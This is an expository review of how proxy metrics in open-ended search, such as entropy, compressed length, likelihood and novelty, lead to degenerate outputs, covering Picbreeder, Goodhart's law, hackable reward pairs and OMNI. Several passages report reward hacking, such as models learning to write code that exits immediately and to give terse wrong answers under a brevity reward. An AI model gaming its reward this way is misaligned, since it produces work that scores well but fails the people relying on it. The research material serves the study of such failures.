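# Single and weighted automated metrics in open-ended search: degenerate outputs and trade-offs

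## Proxy metrics, open-ended search and degenerate outputs

Open-ended search is meant to keep producing new and worthwhile outputs, with no single target to reach. Researchers have run such searches over images, tasks for a simulated agent to learn, and text from language models. Open-ended search lacks the built-in test of success that an ordinary optimisation problem has, such as the length of a route or the number of errors. A person or program must still decide at every step which outputs to keep and build on. A program usually decides by a proxy metric, a computable score that stands in for a quality people care about but cannot compute directly.

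A search that maximises a single proxy metric often ends in degenerate outputs, such as a blank picture, a screen of static, or the same sentence repeated over and over. These outputs score high on the metric but are worthless for the intended purpose. A common remedy is to combine several weighted metrics, but this can replace one of these failures with another.

### Picbreeder

The standard example of open-ended search is Picbreeder, a website that opened on 1 August 2007 and let visitors breed pictures. Secretan, Beato and colleagues describe how it worked in *Picbreeder* (2011). A visitor saw 15 images and picked between one and 14 that they liked. The program then mated and mutated the chosen images to make a new generation, and the visitor chose again. Visitors could publish an image when they were satisfied with it, and others could then "branch" it, which meant breeding from that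 image instead of starting from scratch.

A small neural network generated each image by taking the position of each pixel as input and returning that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Mutation altered the network's connections and sometimes added new parts, which allowed later pictures to become more intricate than their ancestors.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) explains that Picbreeder's users had no set target, so someone whose egg happened to mutate into a teapot could pursue the teapot. By August 2010 the site held over 7,500 published images, including faces, fish, landscapes and planets, and 88.1% of them descended from another published image. The average published image had about 151 generations of breeding behind it, whereas a single person usually tires after 10 to 20. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues have since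 rebuilt the system with vision-language models in place of the visitors, and they still treat it as the canonical case of open-ended search in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026).

The visitors supplied the judgement, which is slow, and this is the practical reason to automate the choice. An earlier website, the Living Image Project, asked the public to vote on each generation of images and completed 25 generations in 14 months, with 8,346 votes. Automating the choice is difficult because people can easily say whether they like a picture but find it very hard to write down why. Secretan and colleagues checked whether some easily computed properties were related to users' ratings. The correlation with the average rating was only 0.088 for the number of generations, 0.12 for the number of nodes in the network and 0.11 for the number of connections, where 1 would mean perfect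 agreement. These figures probably understate the link somewhat, because the average image had fewer than two ratings and every published image had already been selected by one person. Even so, the complexity of the network would have been a very poor proxy for appeal.

### Goodhart's law and hackable pairs

Even a much better correlation could vanish once someone starts to rely on it. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975. As Goodhart (2006) repeats it, a regularity seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) quotes the more familiar version from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and applies it to open-ended search. An agent rewarded for novelty may produce endless trivial solutions that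 differ only on the surface.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, two of which matter most here. Regressional Goodhart requires only that the metric correlate imperfectly with the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets tall players, some of whom cannot play. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leaves the range in which the correlation held. Suppose that more detailed pictures tend to be better among those people have published. The most detailed picture possible is still random noise. Typical outputs do not show this problem, so a metric can look sound on every available example and fail only once a search has moved far enough beyond them.

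*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the metric is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between metric and goal. Long tails, where very large discrepancies are rare but not negligible, favour the strong form.

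Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a precise definition. It concerns policies, meaning rules for choosing actions; in open-ended search, a policy is any way of producing outputs. Write P(A) for the average proxy score that policy A earns and T(A) for its average true reward. The proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies A and B such that

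P(A) < P(B) and T(A) > T(B).

A proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. The paper illustrates this with a robot that cleans a house of three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true value 1) above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (proxy 0, true value 2), so the pair is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because the proxy sometimes gives equal scores to outcomes the owner values differently but never reverses their order.

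Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards form an unhackable pair only if one is constant or both rank the policies identically. Over a finite set of policies, other unhackable pairs always exist, so a metric's safety depends partly on which policies the search can reach.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is strict, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes the same while calling it canonical. A single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no search would ever move from A to B. A hackable proxy therefore does not always lead to hacking. In earlier experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings.

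The definition also applies to single outputs. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) treats each response of a language model as one action and the policy's value as the average over prompts and responses. Under this interpretation, an image metric is hackable if it scores one screen of static above one good image of a face.

### Three forms of degenerate output

Degenerate outputs can be uniform, pure noise, or one form repeated.

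A uniform output has no internal variation. Examples are an image that is entirely one shade of grey and a page filled with a single repeated word or, in the extreme case, nothing at all. Li and colleagues report a similar result in programming tasks, where language models rewarded partly for fast code learned to write programs that exit immediately and solve nothing.

In pure noise, every part varies independently of the rest, as when a program picks a random colour for each pixel or strings together random words. At 500 by 400 pixels and 24 bits of colour, there are about 9.5 × 10^1,444,943 possible images, and almost all of them are noise, without structure or appeal. The networks behind Picbreeder exclude most of this noise because they tend to produce symmetry and smooth repetition, but according to Kumar and colleagues, the great majority of the images they can produce are still uninterpretable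 blobs.

A form can repeat within an output, as in wallpaper with a single motif or a poem that keeps returning to the same stanza. It can also repeat across outputs. Zhang and colleagues imagine an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations, each a learnable task, though none is worth learning. An image search does the same when it produces a thousand versions of one face with the eyebrows at different angles. In text, the repeated form may be a template. One model that Li and colleagues trained for both correctness and brevity had to find the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, which is 4. The model returned only "Answer: 1", with no working, and in most of their runs the training settled on a single shortcut of this kind.

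The thousand faces show why it matters whether a metric scores single outputs or a whole set. Each face might have high quality, meaning that it serves the purpose of the search well, so a metric that scores the faces one at a time would not detect a problem. The problem is that the set has low diversity, meaning that its members differ little from one another, and only a metric that compares outputs can detect this. Novelty is scored for a single output, but it measures that output's distance from those found before it.

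A diversity metric, by contrast, can give noise a high score. Two screens of static differ at nearly every pixel, so a metric that counts differing pixels will rate a folder of static as highly diverse, although a person could not tell one screen from the next. Earle and colleagues therefore measure quality and diversity separately, and found that random choices during the search could raise diversity while lowering quality.

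### Score profiles and the weighted sum

Since different metrics detect different defects, it is natural to use several. Call them m1 to mK, where K is the number of metrics. The score profile of an output x is the list of scores it receives, m1(x), m2(x) and so on to mK(x). A search usually needs one number to act on, and the simplest way to get it is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results:

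S = w1m1 + w2m2 + ... + wKmK.

If two metrics are each scored from 0 to 1 and weighted at 0.5, an output with the profile (0.6, 0.7) and one with the profile (0.9, 0.4) both get S = 0.65. The sum doesn't show how much each metric contributed. A search can instead compare whole profiles, for instance by keeping the Pareto-optimal outputs, those for which no other output is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one.

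The sum S is itself a proxy metric, so the definition of a hackable pair applies to it as to any single score. Li and colleagues frame the problem this way for language models, with a list of rewards, a rule that combines them into one number, and an unknown true reward against which to judge the result. They locate the fault in the combination, because the combined number can rank policies in the wrong order even when every reward in the list is legitimate.

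### Ranking, steering and training

People use a score to rank finished outputs, to steer a search by using the score to select which outputs become the parents of the next ones, or to train a model by adjusting its parameters towards higher scores. These uses differ in optimisation pressure, which is how hard the process pushes towards high scores, and a metric that works well in one use can fail in another.

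Ranking can only select from what already exists, so no metric can pick static from a list of twenty pictures that contains none. Optimisation pressure grows with the length of the list, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of that growth using language models of the GPT-3 generation. Because collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, they used one large reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels to serve as proxies, and optimised against these proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, which is a form of ranking, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the top one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is used to change the language model itself.

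With both methods, the true score first rose and then fell as optimisation against the proxy continued. For best-of-n, the distance between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n nats. Choosing from 10 answers gives 1.4 nats, from 1,000 about 6, and from 60,000 about 10, so ranking a short list applies mild optimisation pressure, which increases slowly as the list grows. The true score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of that distance and α and β are fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β).

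Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for a comparable gain, though Gao and colleagues warn against using this distance to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning also reached a higher peak true score. But best-of-n ends after a fixed number of samples, while training has no built-in end, so someone has to decide when to stop. The true score in these experiments was itself the output of a model, so the curves describe disagreement between two models and only indirectly disagreement with people.

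A score that ranks finished outputs correctly may still be a poor guide to which intermediate outputs to develop. The Picbreeder ratings are a mild example. Images in the site's top-rated category had on average 0.37 children that also became top-rated, compared with 0.09 for images in general, so the ratings were of some use in choosing what to breed from. Yet Secretan and colleagues found that most top-rated images did not have top-rated parents. A search that bred only from the best-rated images would have missed the lineages that led to most of them.

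In some experiments, researchers took images that people had already bred on Picbreeder and set evolution to reproduce them. Earle and colleagues, reviewing this work, report that evolution fails when resemblance to the target is the only objective. Resemblance would still be an excellent way to rank finished pictures in such a task.

Matching the target does work well for training, however. Kumar and colleagues took a skull image that Picbreeder users had bred and trained a network of fixed structure to reproduce it pixel by pixel, and the copy was effectively identical. They then varied single connection weights in both networks. Some changes to the evolved network opened the mouth or closed an eye while the picture remained a skull, but changes to the trained copy produced only meaningless distortion. No score computed from the two finished pictures could have detected this difference.

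## What search finds when it maximises entropy, compressibility, likelihood or novelty

The easiest proxy metrics to apply are formulas that a program can compute without anyone judging the output. Entropy, compressed length, likelihood and novelty are common choices. For each, one can work out which outputs score highest, and those outputs are usually worthless, though the reason differs by formula.

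### Entropy

Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a symbol is on average. If each symbol x occurs with probability p(x), the entropy is

H = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x),

where the sum runs over all symbols. H is 0 when only one symbol ever occurs. It is largest when all symbols are equally common, and then equals log2 n for n symbols.

An 8×8 grid of black or white cells has an entropy of 0 bits per cell if it is blank. A checkerboard has 32 black cells and 32 white ones, which gives the maximum of 1 bit. Tossing a fair coin for every cell also gives 1 bit, or very slightly less if the colours do not split evenly. Entropy per cell therefore cannot distinguish the checkerboard from noise. About one grid in ten has exactly 32 black cells, and nearly all of those look like static, so a search for maximum entropy will almost certainly find static.

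*Analysis of Information Gain and Kolmogorov Complexity for Aesthetic Evaluation* (Javaheri Javid, Blackwell and colleagues, 2016) shows the same failure with three colours. Two orderly patterns and a random one all have an entropy of 1.58496 bits, which is log2 3, because the formula depends only on how many cells have each colour, not on where they are.

An obvious fix is to count small blocks instead of single cells. With wrapped edges, the 8×8 grid contains 64 overlapping blocks of 2×2 cells, and each block shows one of 16 possible patterns. In a blank grid all 64 blocks are the same, so the entropy over blocks is 0 bits. A checkerboard contains two patterns in equal numbers, which gives 1 bit. In a grid filled by coin flips, all 16 patterns are equally likely, which gives 4 bits in theory but about 3.8 in a typical grid, because 64 blocks rarely divide evenly among 16 patterns.

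| Grid | Entropy per cell (bits) | Entropy over 2×2 blocks (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 |
| Checkerboard | 1 | 1 |
| Black 4×4 square on white | 0.81 | 2.0 |
| Coin-flip noise (typical) | 0.99 | 3.8 |

Block entropy separates the checkerboard from noise, but noise still gets the highest score of the four. A grid reaches 4 bits only if each of the 16 patterns occurs exactly four times. Four copies of a suitable 4×4 patch do this, such as the one with rows 1011, 1000, 0001 and 1101, where 1 stands for black. The resulting speckle repeats every four cells, yet it scores higher than real coin flips because 2×2 blocks are too small to show the repetition. Larger blocks would show it, but the highest-scoring grids would still resemble noise.

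Javaheri Javid and colleagues propose a related measure called information gain, the uncertainty that remains about a cell's colour once a neighbour's colour is known. Their two orderly patterns score 0 bits in one direction and about 1.16 in the other, while the random pattern scores between 1.56 and 1.59 in every direction. The measure therefore distinguishes the patterns and shows which way the orderly ones run. But its maximum is again log2 3, and the random pattern scores just below it.

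### Compressed length

A more general approach measures how short a description of the output can be. The Kolmogorov complexity of a picture is the length of the shortest program that prints it. No algorithm can compute this length in general, but any ordinary compression program gives an upper bound.

A search that maximises compressibility returns the blank grid, because "all white" is about as short as a description gets. The checkerboard's description is nearly as short. A search that maximises compressed length finds a grid with a long description almost at once, because nearly every grid is close to incompressible. Listing the cells of an 8×8 grid takes 64 bits, and there are 2^64 such grids. Fewer than 2^54 descriptions are shorter than 54 bits, so fewer than one grid in a thousand has a description that saves more than 10 bits.

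In *Evolving Structures in Complex Systems*, Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov (2019) saw both ends of this scale in cellular automata. These are grids whose cells all update at each time step by one fixed rule, based only on each cell's state and its neighbours' states. Conway's Game of Life is the best-known example. The physicist Stephen Wolfram sorted such rules into four classes: those that settle into a uniform state, settle into simple repetition, produce disorder, or produce complex, localised structures, some of which travel across the grid.

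Cisneros and colleagues ran all 256 of the simplest one-dimensional cellular automaton rules for 512 steps and compressed each final state with the algorithm used in gzip. The compressed lengths fell into clusters that matched Wolfram's classes. The six rules with the longest compressed states all produced disorder, the uniform and repetitive rules had the shortest, and the complex rules were in between.

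Javaheri Javid and colleagues trace the idea that people prefer a middle level of complexity to the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, who proposed in 1874 that appreciation rises and then falls as a stimulus becomes more complex. Later experiments with images and sounds supported this inverted U. George Birkhoff's 1933 formula for beauty divided order by complexity, but Hans Eysenck concluded from his own experiments that the two should be multiplied.

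Many dull outputs have middle values, so aiming for a middle value does not exclude them. On the 8×8 grid, vertical stripes two cells wide score exactly 2 bits over 2×2 blocks, almost the same as the black square. Cisneros and colleagues raise a similar objection to compressed length, since a middling value may come from an interesting rule or from one whose disorder has not yet spread across the grid.

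### Structure that persists over time

Their alternative was to ask how much of its structure a system keeps as it changes. Let C(A) be the compressed length of the state at one moment, C(B) the compressed length at a later moment, and C(AB) the length when the two states are joined and compressed together. The joint compression score is

μ = (C(A) + C(B)) / C(AB).

If a pattern persists from the first moment to the second, the compressor can store it once and refer back to it, so C(AB) shrinks and the score rises.

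On its own, this score also had a degenerate maximum. The highest-scoring rules copied the state unchanged or shifted it sideways, preserving everything without creating anything new. Cisneros and colleagues then counted a rule only if the compressed length had grown by a set amount between the start and the end of the run. This condition is a gate, meaning that one score counts only when another has reached a required level. With the gate in place, the highest-scoring rules had complex but still structured behaviour.

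The gzip algorithm reads a single line of symbols, so it handles two-dimensional grids badly. For these, Cisneros and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict each cell from its neighbours at time T and recorded its average error, L(T). They then tested the same network on the grid τ steps later, without further training, and computed

μτ = L(T) / L(T+τ).

The score is high when the regularities that the network learned at time T still hold later. A system that keeps producing new disorder makes the network's later predictions worse, which lowers the score. A simpler version uses a lookup table instead of the network, recording how often each colour occurs with each arrangement of neighbours.

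To test these metrics, they generated 500 random rules with three colours and ran each on a 256×256 grid for 1,000 steps. They then labelled the rules by hand, counting a rule as interesting if a person could see non-trivial structure in it, and found 46 interesting rules. Average precision measures how near the top of a ranking the interesting rules are. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random order would score about 0.09 here.

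| Metric | Average precision | Accuracy as a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Call every rule uninteresting | not reported | 0.90 |
| Compressed length within a middle band | not reported | 0.913 |
| Lookup table | 0.069 to 0.102 | 0.926 |
| Neural network | 0.358 to 0.542 | 0.953 |

The ranges cover different neighbourhood sizes and delays. Ranking by the lookup table was no better than chance. The table did somewhat better as a classifier, perhaps because a classifier can accept a middle band of scores, while a ranking always puts either the highest or the lowest scores first.

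The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. Cisneros and colleagues split the rules 70 to 30, and if the figures refer to the 150 held-out rules, they correspond to 135, 137, 139 and 143 correct answers. On that reading, accepting a middle band of compressed length, the most direct test of the inverted U, classified two more rules correctly than labelling every rule uninteresting.

The network's ranking is better evidence. In one setting, its ten highest-scoring rules were all interesting, and its top 100 contained 41 of the 46 interesting rules. But Cisneros and colleagues chose this ratio from several candidates because it scored best on their own data. They also used it only to rank random samples of up to 2,500 rules, from which they picked examples by eye. They did not run a search to maximise the score, so the rules with the highest possible scores could still be degenerate.

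### The noisy television and learning progress

Researchers met the same problem when they tried to build curious agents, programs that choose what to observe and learn from. A simple way to make an agent curious is to reward it for observations that its model predicts badly. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Position*, describe the standard objection, known as the noisy-TV problem. An agent in front of a television showing static can never predict the next frame, so it keeps earning reward for watching static, a degenerate output from which it can learn nothing. This happens because prediction error includes both uncertainty that learning can reduce and randomness that it cannot.

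In several papers from 1991 onwards, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the change in a model's error instead of the error itself. Learning progress is how much an observation improves the model's performance. Compression progress is a stricter version that counts the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe all the data with the model's help. An observation is interesting to the extent that learning from it reduces this total.

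Suppose such an observer looks at a series of 8×8 grids. The observer can make no progress on a blank grid, because it already has a very short description, or on a coin-flip grid, because no shorter description exists. The observer makes some progress on a checkerboard the first time, while working out the rule, and none after that.

*Coherence Progress*, by Schaul, Pape and colleagues, proposes measuring how well the parts of the observation history help to compress one another, and rewarding an observation for raising that value. The paper also points out that several simpler formulas look similar but fail. Rewarding an observation for sharing structure with earlier ones gives the highest score to exact repetition, while rewarding it for the extra bits it adds to the compressed history gives the highest score to unrelated noise.

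If the same incompressible string of n bits keeps arriving, the reward falls as n/2^t, where t is the number of earlier copies. By the eleventh copy it is below a thousandth of n. Schaul and colleagues also tried the measure on the 50 longest Wikipedia articles about animals. Starting from the article on humans, a program repeatedly added whichever article raised the score most. Its options included an empty article, a randomly scrambled one and articles it already had, but it always added an article on a new animal. Maximising the measure did not produce degenerate choices here, but the test was easy because the list held mostly genuine articles and the program could not invent its own.

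Progress measures also have a weakness. They would keep rewarding the silverware-arranging agent that Zhang and colleagues imagined, because it would make a little progress on every new arrangement.

A program can measure its progress only after it has done the learning. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that an open-ended system needs to know beforehand which objects are worth learning from. It could train a second model to predict progress, but they expect this to be difficult because what counts as interesting changes as the first model learns, each training example may require a full round of training, and it is hard to tell which item in a large batch caused an improvement.

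They therefore ask whether past progress predicts future progress, and answer with a theoretical analysis. Imagine an observer who has searched for explanations of an object up to a complexity of t bits and found the last useful one at m bits. If the object comes from a source of random bits, the final explanation is expected to lie about

(t − m) × 2^−(t−m−1)

bits beyond the last one found. For a gap t − m of 4 bits this is 0.5, and for a gap of 10 bits it is about 0.02. Recent progress is a reason to continue, but the longer the observer has gone without a discovery, the less there is to hope for.

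The result depends heavily on where objects come from. If random programs generate them, the observer's hope of further discoveries declines more slowly and is greater when much of the object remains unexplained. If the source strongly favours objects that are quick to compute, the observer should expect no further discoveries. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also concede that the running times in their analysis are physically unrealisable, since they grow faster than any computable function. Their analysis therefore supports following recent progress, but it does not supply a metric that a program could use. They also warn that data AI systems generate for their own training may bring some progress at first and then no more.

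### Likelihood in text

A language model comes with a metric already built in, the probability that it assigns to a text. The model assigns a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, given the tokens before it. The log-likelihood of a whole text is the sum of the logarithms:

log P(y) = log P(y1) + log P(y2 | y1) + ... + log P(yn | y1, ..., yn−1).

The likeliest text is not necessarily the best, even though training raises the log-likelihood of text that people wrote. Log-likelihood is a sum of negative terms, one per token, so each extra token lowers the total. If a model gives each word of a good 20-word sentence a probability of one half, the whole sentence has a probability of about one in a million. An empty answer scores higher if its probability is even slightly above that.

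Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found that the translation a model scores as most likely is often empty. Translation programs had always relied on approximate methods such as beam search, which extends a few promising partial sentences word by word and drops the rest. Stahlberg and Byrne used an exact search instead. Adding a word can only lower a sentence's score, so they could safely abandon any partial sentence that already scored below the best complete one. They found the most likely German translation for each of 2,169 English sentences, and 51.8% of these translations were empty.

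As a result, the exact search scored only 2.1 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, while beam search with ten candidates scored 30.3. Beam search missed the likeliest output for 57.7% of the sentences, which kept it from returning empty translations. The empty translation was also the likeliest output for between 25.8% and 47.7% of sentences in three other model designs, and for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens in the main model.

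Stahlberg and Byrne then forbade translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence. Many of the results clustered just above the limit, which suggests a general bias towards short outputs, not just empty ones. Dividing the score by sentence length brought the lengths back to normal, but exact search still scored slightly lower than ordinary beam search (36.4 against 37.0 BLEU on the subset they tested).

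In open-ended writing, the more familiar failure is repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI language model, continue the openings of web pages in several ways. They checked whether each continuation ended in a loop, with a phrase repeated at least three times. They also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates for each next word. Low perplexity means high likelihood per word.

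| Source of text | Perplexity | Ends in repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28 |
| Likeliest next word at every step | 1.50 | 73.66 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94 |
| Random draws from all words | 22.73 | 0.22 |
| Random draws from the likeliest 95% | 13.13 | 0.36 |

Wider beams appeared to reduce repetition, but largely because they made the text shorter. With 64 or more candidates, generation tended to stop immediately, producing the same empty output that Stahlberg and Byrne found. For nearly every phrase Holtzman and colleagues tried, each repetition also led GPT-2 to assign a higher probability to the next.

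Unrestricted random sampling avoids loops but tends to produce incoherent text, because a model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of words that are each very unlikely at a given point but together are drawn too often. Holtzman and colleagues therefore proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%. The resulting text had a perplexity close to that of human text, and the method scored best on a combined test of human judgement and statistics.

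In these results, human writing falls in the middle of the likelihood scale, just as the complex automata fell in the middle of the compression scale. *Mirostat* (Varshney, 2020) builds on this observation by adjusting the number of candidate words during writing to keep perplexity near a preset target. With too few candidates, perplexity drifts down and the text becomes repetitive (the "boredom trap"), while with too many it drifts up and the text becomes incoherent (the "confusion trap"). Like any middle target, this one rules out both failures but doesn't guarantee that the remaining text is good.

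Holtzman and colleagues suspected that natural text could never be the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives a different explanation, which works even for a perfectly trained model. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction ε of the training examples contains one of 10 bad outputs instead, a good translation remains the likeliest output as long as ε is below one third. If a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, each one is so improbable that a bad output becomes the likeliest unless ε is below 7.9 × 10^−30. The more good answers a task has, the less contamination it takes to make a bad output the likeliest, so open-ended tasks are the most vulnerable.

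Their experiments fit this account. They gave 1,000 instructions to LLaMA-7B, a model Meta released in 2023, and to Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions that others had trained further to follow instructions. Using an improved exact search, they found that the most likely response was empty for 70.7% of prompts with LLaMA-7B, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. For Alpaca and Guanaco, the prompts with empty responses were mostly open-ended questions without a single clear answer. Some of the non-empty responses were degenerate in new ways, such as copying the prompt.

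However, likelihood was useful over part of its range. When Yoshida and colleagues fixed the length of the output, the most likely sentences from a translation model and a story-writing model were nearly always fluent, as long as the fixed length was long enough. They could run this search only for outputs of up to 12 tokens.

Later work still finds the repetition, but mostly in models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models of this kind, with up to 32 billion parameters, on school mathematics contest problems, which have a single right answer. They counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. When the models always chose the most likely next token, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter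 version in 37%. Several ordinary instruction-following models looped little.

Pipis and colleagues attribute much of this to imperfect learning. Suppose at some point the right step has a probability of 0.7 in the training data, and restating an earlier fact has 0.3. A model that cannot tell the right step from four alternatives spreads the 0.7 over five options, giving each 0.14. Restating the fact is then the most likely choice, and the model may choose it repeatedly. Making the sampling more random largely removed the loops, but the smaller models still wrote much longer responses than the larger model whose outputs they were trained on.

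*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers have largely stopped using beam search, which looks for high-likelihood text, in conversation and creative writing. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of generation methods, describes beam search as prone to repetition and better suited to tasks such as translation, where output length is fairly predictable.

### Novelty search

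Entropy, compressed length and likelihood score an output by itself. Novelty search compares it with earlier outputs, and rewards nothing else. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, give the usual formula. The novelty of an output x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × (dist(x, μ1) + ... + dist(x, μk)),

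where μ1 to μk are the k most similar outputs among the current candidates and an archive, the stored collection of outputs that the search has kept. An output whose novelty exceeds a threshold enters the archive, which lowers the score of anything similar that comes later. The formula has no fixed maximum, since the best-scoring output changes as the archive fills.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search with a simulated robot in a maze. The robot could sense nearby walls and the general direction of the goal, and evolution had to find a neural network that steered it there. Rewarding robots for ending closer to the goal made evolution keep those that ended up in dead ends near it and discard those that had moved away, although the only open route began by leading away from the goal. Researchers call an objective like this deceptive.

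Lehman and Stanley defined a robot's behaviour as the place where it stopped, and rewarded robots for stopping somewhere new. Early robots stood still, ran into corners or drove in circles. Once these behaviours were in the archive, repeating them earned little reward, and only robots that got further into the maze scored well. This solved the deceptive mazes significantly more often than rewarding closeness to the goal did. Woolley and Stanley also use deception to explain why they failed to re-evolve Picbreeder images by rewarding resemblance to them. Users had bred one of the images, a skull, in 74 generations, but 20 automated runs of 30,000 generations each did not reproduce it.

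The maze suits novelty search because its walls limit where the robot can stop. Many different neural networks lead to the same stopping point, so the search runs out of trivial behaviours fairly quickly. Woolley and Stanley report that novelty search gets lost in less restricted settings.

In the 8×8 example, let the distance between two grids be the number of cells in which they differ. Moving the black 4×4 square one cell to the side changes 8 cells, while two coin-flip grids differ in about 32. Even with a thousand random grids in the archive, a new one typically differs from its closest predecessor in about 20 cells, so it still scores higher for novelty than the moved square. The archive would need some 2.5 billion random grids before a new one had an even chance of lying within 8 cells of an old one, and there are vastly more possible images at realistic picture sizes. The result therefore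 depends heavily on how distance is measured. Some researchers measure it between learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained network assigns to images so that similar-looking ones are close together.

Others combine novelty with further scores. Woolley and Stanley object that if one of those scores is a deceptive objective, it reintroduces the deception. They proposed that a person choose which candidates to develop while novelty search supplies new ones. In the mazes, this method found solutions with a third to a quarter of the effort that pure novelty search needed, and eight to ten times faster, even counting the time people spent choosing. However, it requires human labour that automatic metrics were meant to save.

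### Minimal criteria

One automatic way to limit endless trivial variation is a minimal criterion, a gate that an output must pass before its novelty counts. In a maze, the robot might have to move some distance from the start. A curious agent's predictions might have to improve after it has watched something for a while, which would exclude the television static. The growth requirement that Cisneros and colleagues added to their joint compression score worked the same way and removed the rules that merely copied or shifted their input.

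Using a metric as a pass/fail criterion, rather than as an extra term in the score, keeps the search from pushing it to its extreme, because an output that has passed gains nothing from exceeding the requirement. For example, a search that minimises block entropy would end with a blank grid, but one that only has to keep block entropy below 3 bits would not.

The same requirement excludes typical coin-flip grids, which score about 3.8 bits, and admits the black square. But it also admits every grid that is white except for a single 4×4 patch, because such a grid can never score more than 2.5 bits. There are 65,536 ways to fill the patch and 64 places to put it, and most of these fillings are noise. Novelty search could spend a very long time on these grids. Whoever sets the criterion could add a condition to exclude them, but only after noticing the problem.

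## Learned metrics and models as judges of interest

A minimal criterion excludes only the trivial outputs that its author foresaw. Zhang and colleagues argue that the problem is general. Optimising the many existing formulas for novelty, diversity and curiosity has often produced outputs that fit the formula but miss its purpose. They expect new formulas to fail in the same way, because people can recognise what is interesting without being able to define it. Their method, OMNI, instead uses a language model to judge what is interesting, since language models learn from the great deal that people write about what interests and bores them.

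### OMNI

OMNI chooses practice tasks for a simulated agent. A program first estimates learning progress by keeping two running averages of the agent's success rate on each task, one quick to change and one slow. A wide gap between them means that the agent is improving at the task or forgetting it, and the program gives such tasks a high sampling weight. A language model is then given the tasks the agent already does well and labels the others interesting or boring. The program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001, so even very high learning progress can hardly make up for a "boring" label, as it could if the program added the two scores instead.

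The first test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues took 15 tasks they considered interesting and added 90 boring ones that differed only in a number, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent could never complete. The second test used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 written instructions, most very hard to learn. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs, counting a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

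| How the program chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| By learning progress and a language model's labels | 82 | 14 | 8 |

The labels came from GPT-3 in Crafter and GPT-4 in BabyAI, and they worked almost as well as labels from an oracle built for comparison. However, the boring tasks were easy to spot. Those in Crafter repeated an interesting task with a different number, and those in two further tests joined two interesting tasks or reworded one. A language model can detect all of these from the wording alone. The experiments didn't test whether a model could tell a worthwhile new task from a pointless one that only sounded new.

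In a third environment, a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 generated the tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with two when the program used learning progress to choose among randomly generated tasks, and none when it chose among them with equal probability. Part of this gap probably arose because the random tasks were harder. They could require up to ten successive states of the kitchen, while GPT-4 had information about what the agent could already do and suggested tasks such as picking up a knife.

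In all three environments, no part of the system learned to produce tasks that the language model would label interesting. Zhang and colleagues warn that if someone trained a task generator to earn that label, it might stop being a good indicator, as Goodhart's law predicts. They suggest collecting fresh human ratings as the search proceeds and retraining the judge model on them.

### ASAL

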